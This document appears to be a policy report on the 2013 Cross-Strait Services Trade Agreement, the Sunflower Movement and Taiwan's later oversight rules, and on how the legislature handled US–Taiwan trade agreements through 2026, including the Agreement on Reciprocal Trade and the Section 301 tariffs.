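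Jang concluded that the deal was lopsided. Brookings' *The Economics of the Cross-Strait Services Agreement* reports that economists still expected Taiwan to gain more than China, because China's market is so much bigger. For instance, Taiwanese securities firms could own up to 51 percent of a fully licensed business in China, and Taiwanese banks could open more branches in Fujian.

### The economic estimates

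The government did not publish an economic assessment until 16 July 2013, more than three weeks after the signing. Lin Wan-yi, a professor of social work, complained in *兩岸服務貿易協議對臺灣社會的影響* (2013) that it appeared only after a public outcry. The assessment, which the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research prepared with the economics ministry, forecast that the agreement would raise Taiwan's GDP by 0.025 to 0.034 percent, or $97 million to $134 million, and create 11,380 to 11,923 jobs. More than 5,000 of the jobs would be in wholesale and retail, according to slides on National Taiwan University's website.

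These are tiny gains, about $4 to $6 per resident, and the institution expected them to take ten years to appear. (Some reports describe the percentages as extra growth every year. The dollar figures fit a single lasting rise in output much better.)

The economics minister, Chang Chia-juch, therefore relied on broader arguments. He said the agreement would "open a door" for Taiwan, push local companies to improve their service, and help its chances of joining large regional trade deals, the Trans-Pacific Partnership and the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (Ku, 2013, *Service pact will bring more good than bad*). *Cross-strait services pact an opportunity for Taiwan* (2013), published in the Taiwanese foreign ministry's magazine Taiwan Today, called the pact possibly the biggest achievement in relations with the mainland since 2008.

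Critics attacked the estimate's method as well as its timing. The institution used a standard model of world trade that left out effects on security, society and the movement of skilled workers. Kenneth Lin, another economist at National Taiwan University, told Ku that the model did not suit services, because customers care more about quality than price when buying them. Lin also thought Chinese companies would be unusually strong competitors in Taiwan because they could serve customers in the same language.

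Most of the businesses at risk were small. Chiang notes that small and medium-sized companies made up 98 percent of Taiwan's service companies and employed 84 percent of the sector's workers, but made only 31 percent of its domestic sales. According to Brookings, three state-owned groups dominated China's $158.6 billion travel market, while more than 3,000 companies shared Taiwan's $744 million market. It was unclear whether the agreement offered any help to people who lost their businesses.

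President Ma Ying-jeou warned repeatedly that Taiwan would fall far behind South Korea if it did not approve the CSSTA quickly. Taiwan never approved it, and in 2022 its GDP per head overtook South Korea's for the first time in twenty years, as Jang pointed out in the Taipei Times in 2023. This disproves Ma's warning, but it does not show that the CSSTA would have done harm, because world demand for Taiwanese chips had far more to do with the result than the agreement's fate.

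### The security arguments

Jang also feared that Chinese companies, many of them state-owned, would gain control of services that Taiwan could not safely leave to them. Owning banks would give them influence over the flow of money, and owning transport companies would give them influence over the flow of goods. Printing and entertainment companies could affect what people in Taiwan read and watched. Publishing was not on Taiwan's list, but printing, wholesale and retail were, so a Chinese group could have owned much of the chain between a publisher and its readers.

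Taiwan had agreed to open three kinds of telecom data service, and more than 200 professors and industry experts warned that this could expose networks to Chinese surveillance or sabotage.

The rules on staff raised a separate concern. A Chinese investor who put in $200,000 could bring two people to Taiwan, plus one more for each additional $500,000, up to seven. They could stay for three years and renew without limit. Jang called this immigration in disguise and pointed out that owners might present a spouse as a manager and adult children as specialists. However, the agreement did not open Taiwan's ordinary job market, and the limit of seven people per investor made a large influx unlikely unless many investors came.

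Chiang raised a better objection to the security case. Blocking the CSSTA would not keep Chinese state companies out, because they could already invest through other places. In 2013, 29 percent of Taiwan's inward investment came from British territories in the Caribbean, where many of these companies have subsidiaries. Checking more closely who owned each investor would have dealt with this indirect investment whether or not the legislature approved the agreement.

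Many opponents feared the agreement's political consequences. Brookings' *Beyond the Cross-Strait Trade in Services Agreement* suggests that Beijing was willing to make large economic concessions because it hoped closer ties would lead to peaceful unification. If so, generous terms were a reason for suspicion, which made the agreement very hard to defend on its merits.

### A vote or a filing

Taiwan's treaty rules did not cover the CSSTA, because the constitutional judges had left agreements with the mainland outside them in 1993. The CSSTA instead fell under the Act Governing Relations between the People of the Taiwan Area and the Mainland Area. Under Article 5, a cross-strait agreement needs the legislature's approval if it requires changing a statute or regulates something that only a statute can regulate. Any other agreement goes to the legislature only for the record. In both cases,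 legislators receive the text after the two sides have signed it.

The Executive Yuan sent the CSSTA to the legislature for the record. It reasoned that existing law already let ministries decide which sectors mainland investors could enter, so no statute had to change.

Legislators from both main parties rejected this. On 25 June 2013, four days after the signing, the party caucuses agreed that the legislature would review and vote on the main text clause by clause and on the lists of sectors item by item. They ruled out a single vote on the whole package and required the legislature's approval before the agreement could take effect.

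In September the parties added 16 public hearings, with the KMT and the DPP, then in opposition, chairing eight each. The KMT held its eight within a week, and some civic groups and affected businesses were not invited or heard about a hearing at the last minute. The DPP took months to complete its hearings. Chang Ching-chung, the KMT legislator who chaired the first set, told participants that the legislature had to adopt the agreement without amendment, which left the purpose of the hearings unclear.

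*Trade pact open to amendment* (2013), a newspaper commentary from that month, accepted that legislators could not sit in on trade talks without putting confidentiality at risk. But it said that governments normally consult the people an agreement will affect most and keep legislative leaders informed of the general direction of talks, and that Taiwan's government had not let the legislature debate these talks at all.

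Jang wanted Taiwan to renegotiate and cited the trade agreement between the United States and South Korea. The two governments signed it in 2007, met resistance in Congress over beef and cars, and agreed on changes in December 2010. The revised agreement, which let the United States keep its 2.5 percent tariff on Korean cars for four more years, took effect in March 2012. A signed trade agreement can therefore be reopened, but this can take years, and the United States had far more power over South Korea than Taiwan had over China.

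By March 2014 the hearings had given way to a fight over who would run the committee's review. On 17 March DPP legislators blocked the podium. Chang, standing elsewhere in the room, took about thirty seconds to announce that the committee's review was over. The legal claim behind the announcement ran as follows:

1. The cabinet had sent the agreement for the record, so it did not need approval as a treaty or a bill would.
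2. The legislature should therefore handle it like an administrative order, a rule that a ministry makes under powers a statute has given it.
3. Article 61 of the law on the legislature's powers gives a committee three months to review an administrative order. If the committee does not finish, the law treats the order as reviewed.
4. More than three months had passed, so the agreement could go to the full legislature.

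The next morning, even legislators were unsure where the agreement stood, according to Focus Taiwan's *Service trade pact status unclear in Legislature* (2014). Focus Taiwan also reported that the legislature cancelled that day's floor meeting amid DPP protests. Some accounts said a final vote was expected on 21 March. But if it was an administrative order, the full legislature only had to note that it had received the agreement.

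Chang's claim was weak. A ministry can withdraw its own order, whereas the CSSTA would have committed Taiwan to keeping 64 sectors open for as long as the agreement lasted. Article 61 also allows the legislature to extend the deadline once. Above all, the KMT had promised a clause-by-clause vote but was now relying on a deadline that made sense only if no vote was needed.

The KMT had a real grievance, since it held a majority and the DPP had physically prevented the committee from working. The June promise was also a bargain between parties, with no legal penalty for breaking it. A law that clearly required a vote would have left Chang no argument, and the students soon demanded such a law.

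### Twenty-four days in the chamber

At about 9 p.m. on 18 March, several hundred students and activists climbed the fence around the Legislative Yuan and broke into the chamber. They tied seats together to block the doors, and about 300 of them held out overnight against several police attempts to remove them. Thousands of supporters gathered outside. The protest took its name from the sunflowers that a florist sent.

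The movement's best-known leaders were two students, Lin Fei-fan and Chen Wei-ting, and the legal scholar Huang Kuo-chang, who later led the Taiwan People's Party. At first the occupiers wanted the committee to resume its clause-by-clause review. Within days they wanted the government to withdraw the agreement, and the legislature to pass a law on overseeing agreements with China before it considered the CSSTA again. They also called for a citizens' conference on the constitution.

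Premier Jiang Yi-huah met demonstrators on 22 March but refused to drop the agreement, and Ma repeated the refusal the next day. That evening another group of protesters broke into the Executive Yuan. Jiang ordered them removed, and about 1,000 riot police and other officers used water cannon and batons to clear the building and its grounds by five the next morning. More than 150 people were injured, and police arrested 61. The Association of Taiwan Journalists listed more than ten attacks on reporters.

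The legislature stayed calmer because its speaker, Wang Jin-pyng, had promised on 20 March not to use force. Wang belonged to the KMT but was on bad terms with Ma, who had tried to have him expelled from the party six months earlier. Wang declined to meet Ma to discuss a response, saying legislators needed to reach a compromise first.

On 30 March the protesters rallied on the boulevard in front of the Presidential Office. Lin Fei-fan announced a crowd of 500,000, while the police counted about 116,000, or one in every 200 people in Taiwan.

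Wang ended the stalemate on 6 April by entering the chamber and promising not to convene the party caucuses to negotiate on the CSSTA until the legislature had passed an oversight law. The promise concerned his own powers as speaker, so he did not need the president's agreement, and he had not asked for it. The Presidential Office said that Ma had not known about it beforehand. A KMT caucus official complained that Wang had not told the party about his plan, although KMT legislators had stood around him while he read the statement. The students cleaned the chamber and left on the evening of 10 April.

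### The court cases

The courts ruled differently on the occupations of the two buildings. In March 2017 the Taipei District Court acquitted Lin, Chen and Huang of inciting others to break the law at the legislature, and the High Court upheld the acquittals a year later.

In April 2020, the High Court convicted seven protesters of incitement and other offences over the Executive Yuan protest. They appealed, arguing civil disobedience. The Supreme Court held that they had gone beyond what civil disobedience could excuse, but it overturned the incitement convictions because they had at most helped other people commit offences. It returned the case to the High Court, which closed it because the government had by then withdrawn most of its complaints. The DPP cabinet had begun withdrawing complaints soon after it took office in May 2016, when it dropped the previous government's action against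 126 people. Courts did convict 11 others of damaging property or obstructing officers.

Protesters also sued the authorities. In August 2015 the district court found that police had broken the law on the use of police weapons and ordered the city to pay one injured man NT$30,000, or about $900. Thirty others then asked the city for NT$10 million.

### Who sat outside, and what the public thought

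Between 25 and 29 March, volunteers from National Taipei University's sociology department surveyed the protesters sitting around the legislature. They sampled systematically at different times of day and conducted interviews face to face. *Outcry Outside the Legislature* (2015) reports 989 valid responses and a response rate of 98.4 percent. About three in four participants were under 30. They came from a wide range of jobs, universities and fields of study, and most said coming had been their own decision.

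The surveyed protesters got their news about the protest mainly from the internet, yet very few said that people they knew online had persuaded them to come. In a second study of the same data, *網絡社會運動時代的來臨？*, Chen Wan-chi, Chang Heng-hao and Huang Shu-jen (2016) found that those few put in far more hours than people who came with friends or family. The survey did not cover the occupiers inside the chamber or the much larger crowd of 30 March, so neither study describes the whole movement.

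Polls of the general public found more agreement on how to review the CSSTA than on whether to approve it:

- **Late March.** A poll for the magazine *Business Weekly* found 56.3 percent against the agreement and 22.3 percent in favour. But 80.9 percent said they did not know enough about it.
- **31 March.** The broadcaster TVBS polled 849 adults. In *330 黑衫軍凱道集會後反服貿學運民調* (2014), 59 percent wanted an oversight law before any review, while 27 percent preferred Ma's offer of an immediate clause-by-clause vote. On the occupation itself, 48 percent thought the students had made their point and should leave, and 38 percent wanted them to stay.
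- **7–8 April.** TVBS polled 975 adults about Wang's promise. It had the support of 65 percent, with 16 percent against. KMT supporters also backed it, by 44 percent to 34.
- **By 1 May.** A poll that National Chengchi University ran for the government found 42.5 percent for the agreement and 40.1 percent against. Most respondents wanted a clause-by-clause review.

The government's poll may have overstated support for the agreement, since the DPP accused officials of publishing only favourable results. Even so, the swing from the March poll is large, and many people who knew little about the CSSTA may have changed their minds once the crisis was over. Support for closer review was much steadier.

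### China, procedure or free trade

Brookings interpreted the 30 March rally as a protest against closed-door negotiation and dependence on one market, not as hostility to trade. Taiwan's other agreements support the last point. In July 2013, less than three weeks after the CSSTA, Taiwan signed a broad trade agreement with New Zealand. Its negotiators had also worked largely in private on that agreement, but the legislature approved it that autumn and no occupation followed. Kenneth Lin attributed this to New Zealand's service companies offering little direct competition. His explanation suggests that some people did object to competition, though mainly from large, nearby Chinese companies.

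The New Zealand case also counts against explaining the movement by procedure alone. If secrecy and a late vote were enough to cause mass protests, that agreement should have caused them too. Tsai Chia-hung and Chen Lu-huei tested the two explanations against each other in *「中國因素」或是「公民不服從」？* (2015). They repeatedly polled the same respondents online, which reduces the risk that people had adjusted their other opinions to match their view of the protest. After they controlled for party loyalty and attitudes to civil disobedience, feelings about China were the main predictor of support for the movement.

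In 2008 only 20 percent of Taiwanese respondents feared that Beijing would use the economy to force a political concession, according to a survey by Emerson Niou of Duke University cited by the Global Taiwan Institute. The share later rose sharply, which may explain why ECFA, also an agreement with China, got through the legislature within two months of its signing in 2010 while the CSSTA did not. General distrust of government explains less, since it has stayed at around 75 percent in surveys since 2000, according to the Taiwan Empirical Survey Data Platform's *Taiwan's Sunflower Movement and the Older Generation* (2025).

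Along with China, the broken promise helps explain the timing of the occupation. Opponents could have occupied the legislature over the agreement's contents at any point in the previous nine months, but they did so the day after Chang's announcement. The broken promise gave people who were merely uneasy about the CSSTA a reason to join those who hated it, and anyone could understand it without reading the lists of sectors.

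The students' main demand combined the two complaints by asking for a law on agreements with China, rather than on trade agreements or treaties in general. They thought ordinary procedures might be adequate for agreements with New Zealand, but did not trust them for agreements with a government that wanted to absorb Taiwan. Wu Jieh-min (2022), in *Sunflower Occupy Movement (Taiwan)*, adds that the occupation hardened public views of Chinese influence, so later surveys partly measure the movement's own effect.

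Many accounts attribute the protest's success to the feud between Ma and Wang, without which the police might well have cleared the chamber in the first week. Charles Wu's *How Public Opinion Shapes Taiwan's Sunflower Movement* (2019) gives more weight to public opinion. The two explanations are fairly compatible. Wang could defy his own president because most voters, and even a plurality of KMT supporters, agreed with him.

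### The oversight bills

Wang's promise meant that the CSSTA could not proceed until the legislature passed an oversight law. The three main drafts of that law differed most on whether legislators could stop a negotiation or only be informed of it.

The Executive Yuan approved its draft on 3 April 2014, while the students were still in the chamber. Under the draft, officials would have consulted legislators and the public at four stages, from choosing a subject to the period after signature. The cabinet and then the National Security Council would have checked each agreement for security risks. But legislators would not have voted on whether talks could begin.

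Civic groups allied with the students wrote a rival draft of the law for overseeing cross-strait agreements. It would have required the government to submit a negotiating plan for the legislature's approval, publish assessments of each agreement's likely effects and let the public take part. The draft also treated the two sides as two governments, which the KMT and Beijing both rejected.

The KMT still had a majority but could not pass its version over the opposition of the DPP and the protest groups. Focus Taiwan reported that in April 2015 the parties could not even agree to send a bill to committee.

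The DPP then won the presidency and its first legislative majority in January 2016, and its caucus produced a draft on 1 April. According to the Taipei Times, it gave the legislature a role at every stage:

- Before talks, the government would submit a detailed plan, including a security assessment.
- During talks, it would report any preliminary agreement or major change, and could continue only with the legislature's consent.
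- Afterwards, legislators would review the draft agreement clause by clause.

An earlier version gave the legislature 90 days to review a draft agreement and 30 days to review a signed one, with a possible ten-day extension. If the legislature missed the deadline, the agreement would have taken effect automatically. Reporters called this the "Chang Ching-chung clause", after the man whose thirty-second announcement had set off the occupation. The caucus left the clause out, and its secretary-general, Chen Ting-fei, denied that it had ever been included.

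The DPP had 68 of the legislature's 113 seats and kept a majority until 2024, so it could have passed this draft at any time, but it never did. The most likely reason is that the law had lost its immediate purpose, since there were no more negotiations to oversee after Beijing cut off official contact in June 2016. Beijing did so because the new president, Tsai Ing-wen, would not endorse its view that both sides belong to one China.

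Passing the law would also have meant choosing a name for the other side. "The mainland area" would have annoyed the DPP's supporters, and "China", as a separate country, would have provoked Beijing. In May 2016 the new cabinet said that it would continue talks on trade in goods once the oversight bill had passed, according to Focus Taiwan. As long as the bill stayed in the legislature, the government could cite it to explain why those talks, or the CSSTA, had not moved forward. Unfinished bills lapse at the end of each legislative term, so sponsors had to start again in 2020 and 2024.

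### The 2019 rules on political agreements

The DPP did legislate on one kind of agreement. In January 2019 China's president, Xi Jinping, called for talks on unification under a version of "one country, two systems", the formula Beijing uses for Hong Kong. The following month the KMT's chairman, Wu Den-yih, said that his party might sign a peace agreement with Beijing if it returned to power. On 31 May the legislature added Article 5-3 to the act on relations with the mainland. It applies to any cross-strait agreement with constitutional or major political effects, and sets out these steps:

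1. At least 90 days before talks begin, the Executive Yuan sends the legislature a negotiating plan and an assessment of the political effects. Three quarters of all legislators must attend the vote, and three quarters of those present must agree.
2. While talks continue, the negotiators report to the legislature. Half of all its members can order them to stop.
3. The cabinet sends the finished draft to the president. If the president approves it, the cabinet publishes the full text.
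4. The legislature holds hearings and votes again, with the same two thresholds of three quarters.
5. The draft goes to a national referendum, in which more than half of all eligible voters must vote yes.
6. Only then can the negotiators sign.

The CSSTA followed the opposite order and was signed before it was debated. Article 5-3 also forbids any negotiation over giving up or changing Taiwan's status as a sovereign state or its democratic constitutional order, and voids agreements that break the rules.

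These thresholds are close to prohibitive. At least 85 of the 113 legislators must attend, so 29 can block a vote by staying away. The DPP won 51 seats in 2024 and could do this alone. The referendum threshold is even harder to meet. Taiwan had about 19.5 million eligible voters in 2024, so an agreement would need roughly 9.8 million votes in favour. The most any presidential candidate has won is 8.2 million, in 2020.

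The rules would probably not have applied to the CSSTA, whose direct effects were economic. Opponents would have said that its real purpose was political, and the article has no clear test for settling such a dispute. The same dispute could arise over an AI agreement that included Beijing. For ordinary agreements, the choice between a vote and a filing is still made as it was in 2013.

### Where things stood in 2026

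By December 2026 the legislature had apparently still not passed a general oversight law. Opposition politicians have talked of reviving the CSSTA. In June 2023 Ko Wen-je, then the Taiwan People's Party's presidential candidate, called for new talks on it, but after criticism he said an oversight law should come first. The KMT's candidate, Hou Yu-ih, repeated his support for the agreement. Their parties have controlled the legislature since 2024. But the executive negotiates with Beijing, and legislators probably could not approve the old text unless a cabinet resubmitted it, which the DPP cabinet does not want to do.

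Recent arguments concern contacts that bypass the government. On 10 April 2026 the KMT's chairwoman, Cheng Li-wun, met Xi in China. Two days later Beijing announced ten measures on Taiwan, including easier imports of aquaculture products that it had banned, and promised to promote a communication mechanism. *Taiwan dismisses China’s cross-strait package as recycled* (Bruyas, 2026) reported that Premier Cho Jung-tai compared the measures to a gift basket that Beijing kept resending. A cabinet official warned that the KMT could break the law if it coordinated the measures directly with mainland authorities.

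Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, the ministry responsible for relations with China, called the measures "political transactions" between two parties, according to Newsday. It insisted that the two governments must negotiate anything involving public power. The cabinet has proposed a bill requiring legislators to disclose their contacts with Chinese political and military figures, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). The bill would address a gap in all the oversight drafts. The drafts gave legislators control over agreements that Taiwan's government negotiated, but in April Beijing had negotiated nothing with that government.

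## Trade agreements with the United States in the Legislative Yuan, 2023–2026

Taiwan's legislators have been more receptive to agreements with the United States than to the CSSTA. In July 2023 they approved a trade agreement with Washington about eight weeks after the two sides signed it. They have not yet voted on a far larger one, the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART) of February 2026, because the cabinet has not sent it to them.

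### The agreement of 2023

AIT and TECRO signed the first agreement under the US–Taiwan Initiative on 21st-Century Trade on 1 June 2023. It cut no tariffs. According to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), it has chapters on corruption, regulation, licences for service companies, customs and small businesses. It requires regulators, for instance, to consult the public on draft rules and decide on licence applications within a reasonable time, and it lets traders submit customs forms and pay duties electronically.

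Six legislative committees approved the agreement unanimously at a joint meeting, the Taipei Times reported, and the full legislature approved it in late July. The DPP had a majority then and could have passed the agreement alone. The KMT had little reason to object, since electronic customs forms would not hurt Taiwanese farmers or carmakers.

The legislature adopted a KMT motion on the next round of talks, which would cover labour, the environment and agriculture. The motion asked the cabinet to hear from legislators, experts and affected groups before settling those subjects. The KMT whip, William Tseng, also wanted the cabinet to make the details of the talks public.

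The agreement caused more of a dispute in Washington, over who had the power to approve it. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2014), agreements between AIT and TECRO have full force under American law. The Biden administration planned to bring this one into effect without a vote in Congress. Members of both parties objected that the US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade, and Congress passed a law approving the agreement. Biden signed the law in August 2023. It also required the administration to share negotiating texts with Congress in later rounds, but Biden said he would treat this requirement as non-binding where it interfered with his power to negotiate.

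Under the same law, USTR had to certify to Congress that Taiwan had taken the measures needed to comply. The agreement took effect on 10 December 2024, eighteen months after signature, of which Taiwan's legislature took less than two.

### The memorandum of January 2026

The two sides never finished the second round. President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and that summer his administration put a 20 percent duty on Taiwanese goods. It used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives presidents economic powers in national emergencies. Taiwan negotiated to lower the rate, and the talks produced two texts.

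AIT and TECRO signed the first, a memorandum of understanding on investment, on 15 January 2026. The Commerce Department published a fact sheet but not the memorandum, according to *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade Investment* (2026) by the American law firm Thompson Hine. Taiwanese technology companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan would provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees to support such investment. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan commits to investing US$250 billion in U.S. chip sector* (2026) reported that the memorandum set no deadline for the companies' investments and that officials did not make clear whether the total included $165 billion that TSMC had already promised.

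In return, Taiwan would get favourable treatment under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president tax imports that threaten national security. While a Taiwanese company is building a chip factory in America, it can import chips equal to 2.5 times the factory's annual capacity without paying a Section 232 tariff. Once the factory is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times. For a factory that can process 100,000 wafers a year, the allowance is 250,000 wafers during construction and 150,000 afterwards.

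The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Washington wanted 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain in the United States. Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said this would not happen. His ministry expects Taiwan to make about 80 percent of chips at five nanometres or below in 2036. Even if that forecast is somewhat high, an AI agreement would still need access to Taiwan's factories then.

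### The terms of the ART

AIT and TECRO signed the ART in Washington on 12 February. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, attended, according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Oversees Signing of U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026).

The ART is worded carefully on Taiwan's status. AIT and TECRO's *Agreement Between the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office*, the full text of the ART, names the two offices as the parties, each representing a "territory". It uses Taiwan's WTO name for Taiwan's territory. TECRO's designated representative is the cabinet's Office of Trade Negotiations. References to that office also cover any other authority with power over the subject, so the agreement can place duties on the economics ministry without calling it part of a government.

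Global Taiwan Institute's *What's In the New US-Taiwan “Agreement on Reciprocal Trade”?* (2026), an analysis by a Washington think tank, and USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* set out what Taiwan promised:

- **Tariffs.** Taiwan would cut or remove 99 percent of its tariff barriers to American goods. More than 6,300 products would become duty-free at once, including cars, which now face a 17.5 percent tariff. Rice, chicken, oysters and a few other products would keep their present rates.
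- **Standards.** Taiwan would accept cars that meet American safety standards and drop its limit of 75 imported cars per model. It would also accept American approvals of medicines and medical devices.
- **Purchases.** Taiwan plans to buy almost $85 billion of American gas, oil, aircraft, power equipment and other goods from 2025 to 2029.
- **Labour.** Taiwan would ban imports made with forced labour and stop employers from keeping workers' identity documents.
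- **Chips.** Taiwan would align its export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment with the American foreign direct product rule.

The United States promised a 15 percent tariff that would not "stack" on the normal duty. An American importer would pay whichever was higher. A Taiwanese product with a normal duty of 4 percent would face 15 percent, not 19, and one with a normal duty of 18 percent would stay at 18. The average rate, including exemptions, would be 12.33 percent, according to Taiwanese estimates.

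Several clauses in the ART limit what Taiwan can agree with China. The United States may end the ART and bring back its tariffs if Taiwan makes a new bilateral free trade agreement, another preferential economic agreement, or a digital trade agreement with Beijing. The institute assumes that ECFA is safe because it already exists. It is less clear whether a revived CSSTA would count as new, since it never took effect.

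Another clause could directly affect an AI agreement. According to the institute, Taiwan promised to maintain strong research security, including by making no agreements with the PRC on technologies such as AI. The drafters were presumably thinking of joint laboratories, but if Taipei and Beijing both joined a treaty limiting dangerous models, it would be hard to deny that this was an agreement on AI. The United States could solve this by consenting in writing. The problem might not arise if Taiwan accepted the limits through AIT and TECRO, because its only agreement would then be with the American side.

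### Who has the votes

On 27 January, before the ART was ready to sign, the cabinet confirmed that any such agreement would need the legislature's approval, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan-U.S. trade deal requires legislative approval* (2026). The government planned to submit the ART and the memorandum together. It would have struggled to argue that the ART was exempt, because the agreement changes tariffs.

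According to *US, Taiwan Sign Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, a note by the consultancy BowerGroupAsia, the lower American tariff rate was to begin as soon as Washington published it in the Federal Register, while Taiwan's cuts would wait for the legislature. Taiwanese exporters could therefore have had the lower rate before legislators voted, which might have made rejecting the agreement look like breaking a bargain.

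The January 2024 election gave no party a majority of the 113 seats. The KMT won 52, the DPP 51 and the Taiwan People's Party eight. The other two went to independents who usually side with the KMT. In 2025 voters rejected attempts to recall 31 KMT legislators, so the balance survived. (It could shift by a seat or two after the local elections of 28 November 2026, because legislators who become mayors must give up their seats.)

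If everyone votes, the DPP needs six votes from outside the party to approve the ART. The Taiwan People's Party could supply them. Its abstention would not be enough, because the KMT and its two allies could still defeat the agreement by 54 votes to 51.

The KMT said the ART could endanger food safety and hurt Taiwan's carmakers and farmers. Pork is especially contentious. The ART would hold Taiwan to international limits on residues of ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs leaner. In 2020 KMT legislators threw pig offal in the chamber to protest the government's decision to allow imports of pork containing ractopamine. Voters narrowly rejected a ban on those imports in 2021.

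A published assessment of the effects on carmakers and pig farmers would give legislators evidence to debate instead of slogans. The CSSTA's assessment came late, and the delay itself became a grievance. The government gave critics another reason to object by keeping the memorandum private while asking them to approve an investment deal they had not seen.

The Global Taiwan Institute expected the review to begin in March. Judging by the fight over the defence budget, it thought President Lai would have to use a lot of political capital. It also thought Trump would raise tariffs again if approval took too long.

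### The ruling of 20 February

Eight days after the signing, the US Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. The ruling was about what the statute allows, although some reports say the court found the tariffs unconstitutional. It invalidated both the 20 percent duty that Taiwan had negotiated to reduce and the legal basis for the 15 percent duty that was supposed to replace it.

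Trump turned to Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a temporary tariff to address balance-of-payments problems. He announced a worldwide tariff of 15 percent, but by early March the U.S. government was charging only 10 percent. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan-U.S. trade deal still awaiting U.S. notification* (2026) pointed out that this was lower than the 12.33 percent average Taiwan had won under the ART. The comparison makes the temporary tariff look slightly lower than it was, because it was added to normal duties. Still, it was reasonable to ask why Taiwan should open its car and pork markets to get rid of a tariff that no longer existed.

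Opposition legislators suggested renegotiating. Lai replied that Japan, South Korea and others had not reopened their deals, and asked the speaker, the KMT's Han Kuo-yu, for quick approval once the cabinet had submitted the text. However, the cabinet's spokeswoman said it was still assessing "whether the reciprocal trade agreement will be submitted to the legislature for review", according to the Taipei Times.

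Roy Lee of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research defended the deal. He expected Trump to use other laws to reach the same goals and called the ART a "fast-track entry card" for the talks that would follow. He also noted that the ruling did not affect the Section 232 terms. Chips and other computing and telecoms products, which make up more than 70 percent of Taiwan's exports to the United States, depend on Section 232.

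Lee was largely right about what Trump would do, but his argument supported keeping the ART, which Taiwan could do without ratifying it immediately. The March review did not happen. On 3 March Premier Cho Jung-tai said Taiwan was waiting for Washington to explain the agreement's status. Newtalk reported that an economics ministry official said the next day that the government would send the text to legislators after confirming the new American legal basis.

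### New tariffs in July and November

The Section 122 tariff could last only until 24 July. To replace it, USTR had opened two investigations in March under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows tariffs against foreign practices that unfairly burden American commerce. One concerned imports made with forced labour, and the other excess manufacturing capacity.

The first investigation led to tariffs on 60 economies, which took effect on 24 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026). Taiwan's rate was 10 percent on certain goods. USTR had proposed adding this to normal duties but dropped the plan after talks with Taipei. Cheng warned the same day that the rate was not final, because the second investigation was still under way, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026).

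USTR published the results of the second on 25 November and proposed tariffs on 14 economies. Tariffs on Taiwanese goods would be capped at 15 percent without stacking, the same cap as for Japan, South Korea, the European Union and Switzerland, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). The new tariff, which would replace the 10 percent rate, was essentially the ART rate under a different law.

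張 (2026), in *美301調查出爐！對台稅率最高15% 貿易代表署列台灣｢不合理行為及政策｣*, reported that the findings behind USTR's proposal objected to Taiwan's state support for high-tech manufacturing, its past purchases of Russian raw materials and its weak protection of workers. USTR nevertheless said it had taken the ART into account in the proposal. 洪 (2026), in *美擬對台課15％產能過剩關稅*, reported that Cheng expected 2,232 kinds of product to be exempt, more than under the ART.

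The proposal also sets an alternative rate of 25 percent for Taiwan if consultations prove unsatisfactory. Taiwan's negotiators said they were confident that both sides would keep to 15 percent, according to 東森美洲電視's *快訊／美公布14國301調查！台灣獲最低「15%不疊加」* (2026). The public can comment until 5 January 2027, and hearings begin on 25 January. Cheng hoped for a final decision that month, which would leave USTR little time after the hearings.

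Taiwan's parties reacted to news of the coming report much as they had to the ART. A KMT caucus official accused the government of putting the local elections ahead of the economy. A Taiwan People's Party official wanted a formal protest, complaining that Americans called Taiwan a thief even though it bought American weapons and moved advanced chip production to the United States. The DPP caucus was optimistic because Taiwan already had the ART and the memorandum, according to 應 (2026), in *在野籲謹慎應對美301調查報告*.

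On 26 November Cheng said the cabinet would send both texts to the legislature once Washington had completed its procedure and confirmed the 15 percent rate. Kung added that after the ART took effect, Taiwan would still have to amend its tariff law before American cars could enter duty-free, Newtalk reported. The government does not think the two sides need to sign anything again, according to 三立新聞網's *美國301關稅是什麼？* (2026).

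In early December 2026, almost ten months after signature, the cabinet had not submitted the ART, and the legislature had not reviewed or voted on it. The delay is probably lawful, since the cabinet has no statutory deadline, and so far it would be unfair to blame the opposition for it. The cabinet may have been glad to avoid a fight over pork before the local elections, but it had a sound reason to wait anyway, because Washington had not finalized its tariffs.

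### Terms that took effect without a vote

Both governments have started to carry out parts of the deal. In late May the United States announced some of the Section 232 benefits, backdated to 1 May, for goods including car parts, wood products and the metal in aircraft parts.

Taiwan has acted where ministries already had the power. In June, after Washington proposed tariffs over labour concerns, the cabinet said it would use the Foreign Trade Act to restrict imports made with forced labour (Taipei Times, *Taiwan to tighten review of forced labor-linked imports*, 2026). On 30 July, the economics and labour ministries set up a system to block such imports, partly to meet Taiwan's trade commitments to the United States (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan launches mechanism to block imports tied to forced labor*, 2026). The planned controls on AI chips would rest on the same act.

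This is legal because the ministries are using powers the legislature gave them long ago. It also lets Washington see results on the subjects it cares about most. The promise on chip controls could be largely in effect before legislators vote on the agreement that contains it.

Taiwan already has many of the benefits, while most of the concessions that still need legislators' consent are unpopular, such as duty-free American cars and cheaper American pork. An opposition legislator from a farming district would gain little by voting yes, and would do so mainly for fear of losing what Taiwan has. In June, scholars warned in 自由時報 that the United States might raise tariffs if the legislature rejected the agreement, and that Section 301 sets no upper limit. The alternative rate of 25 percent makes that threat fairly concrete.

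### How long the legislature could take

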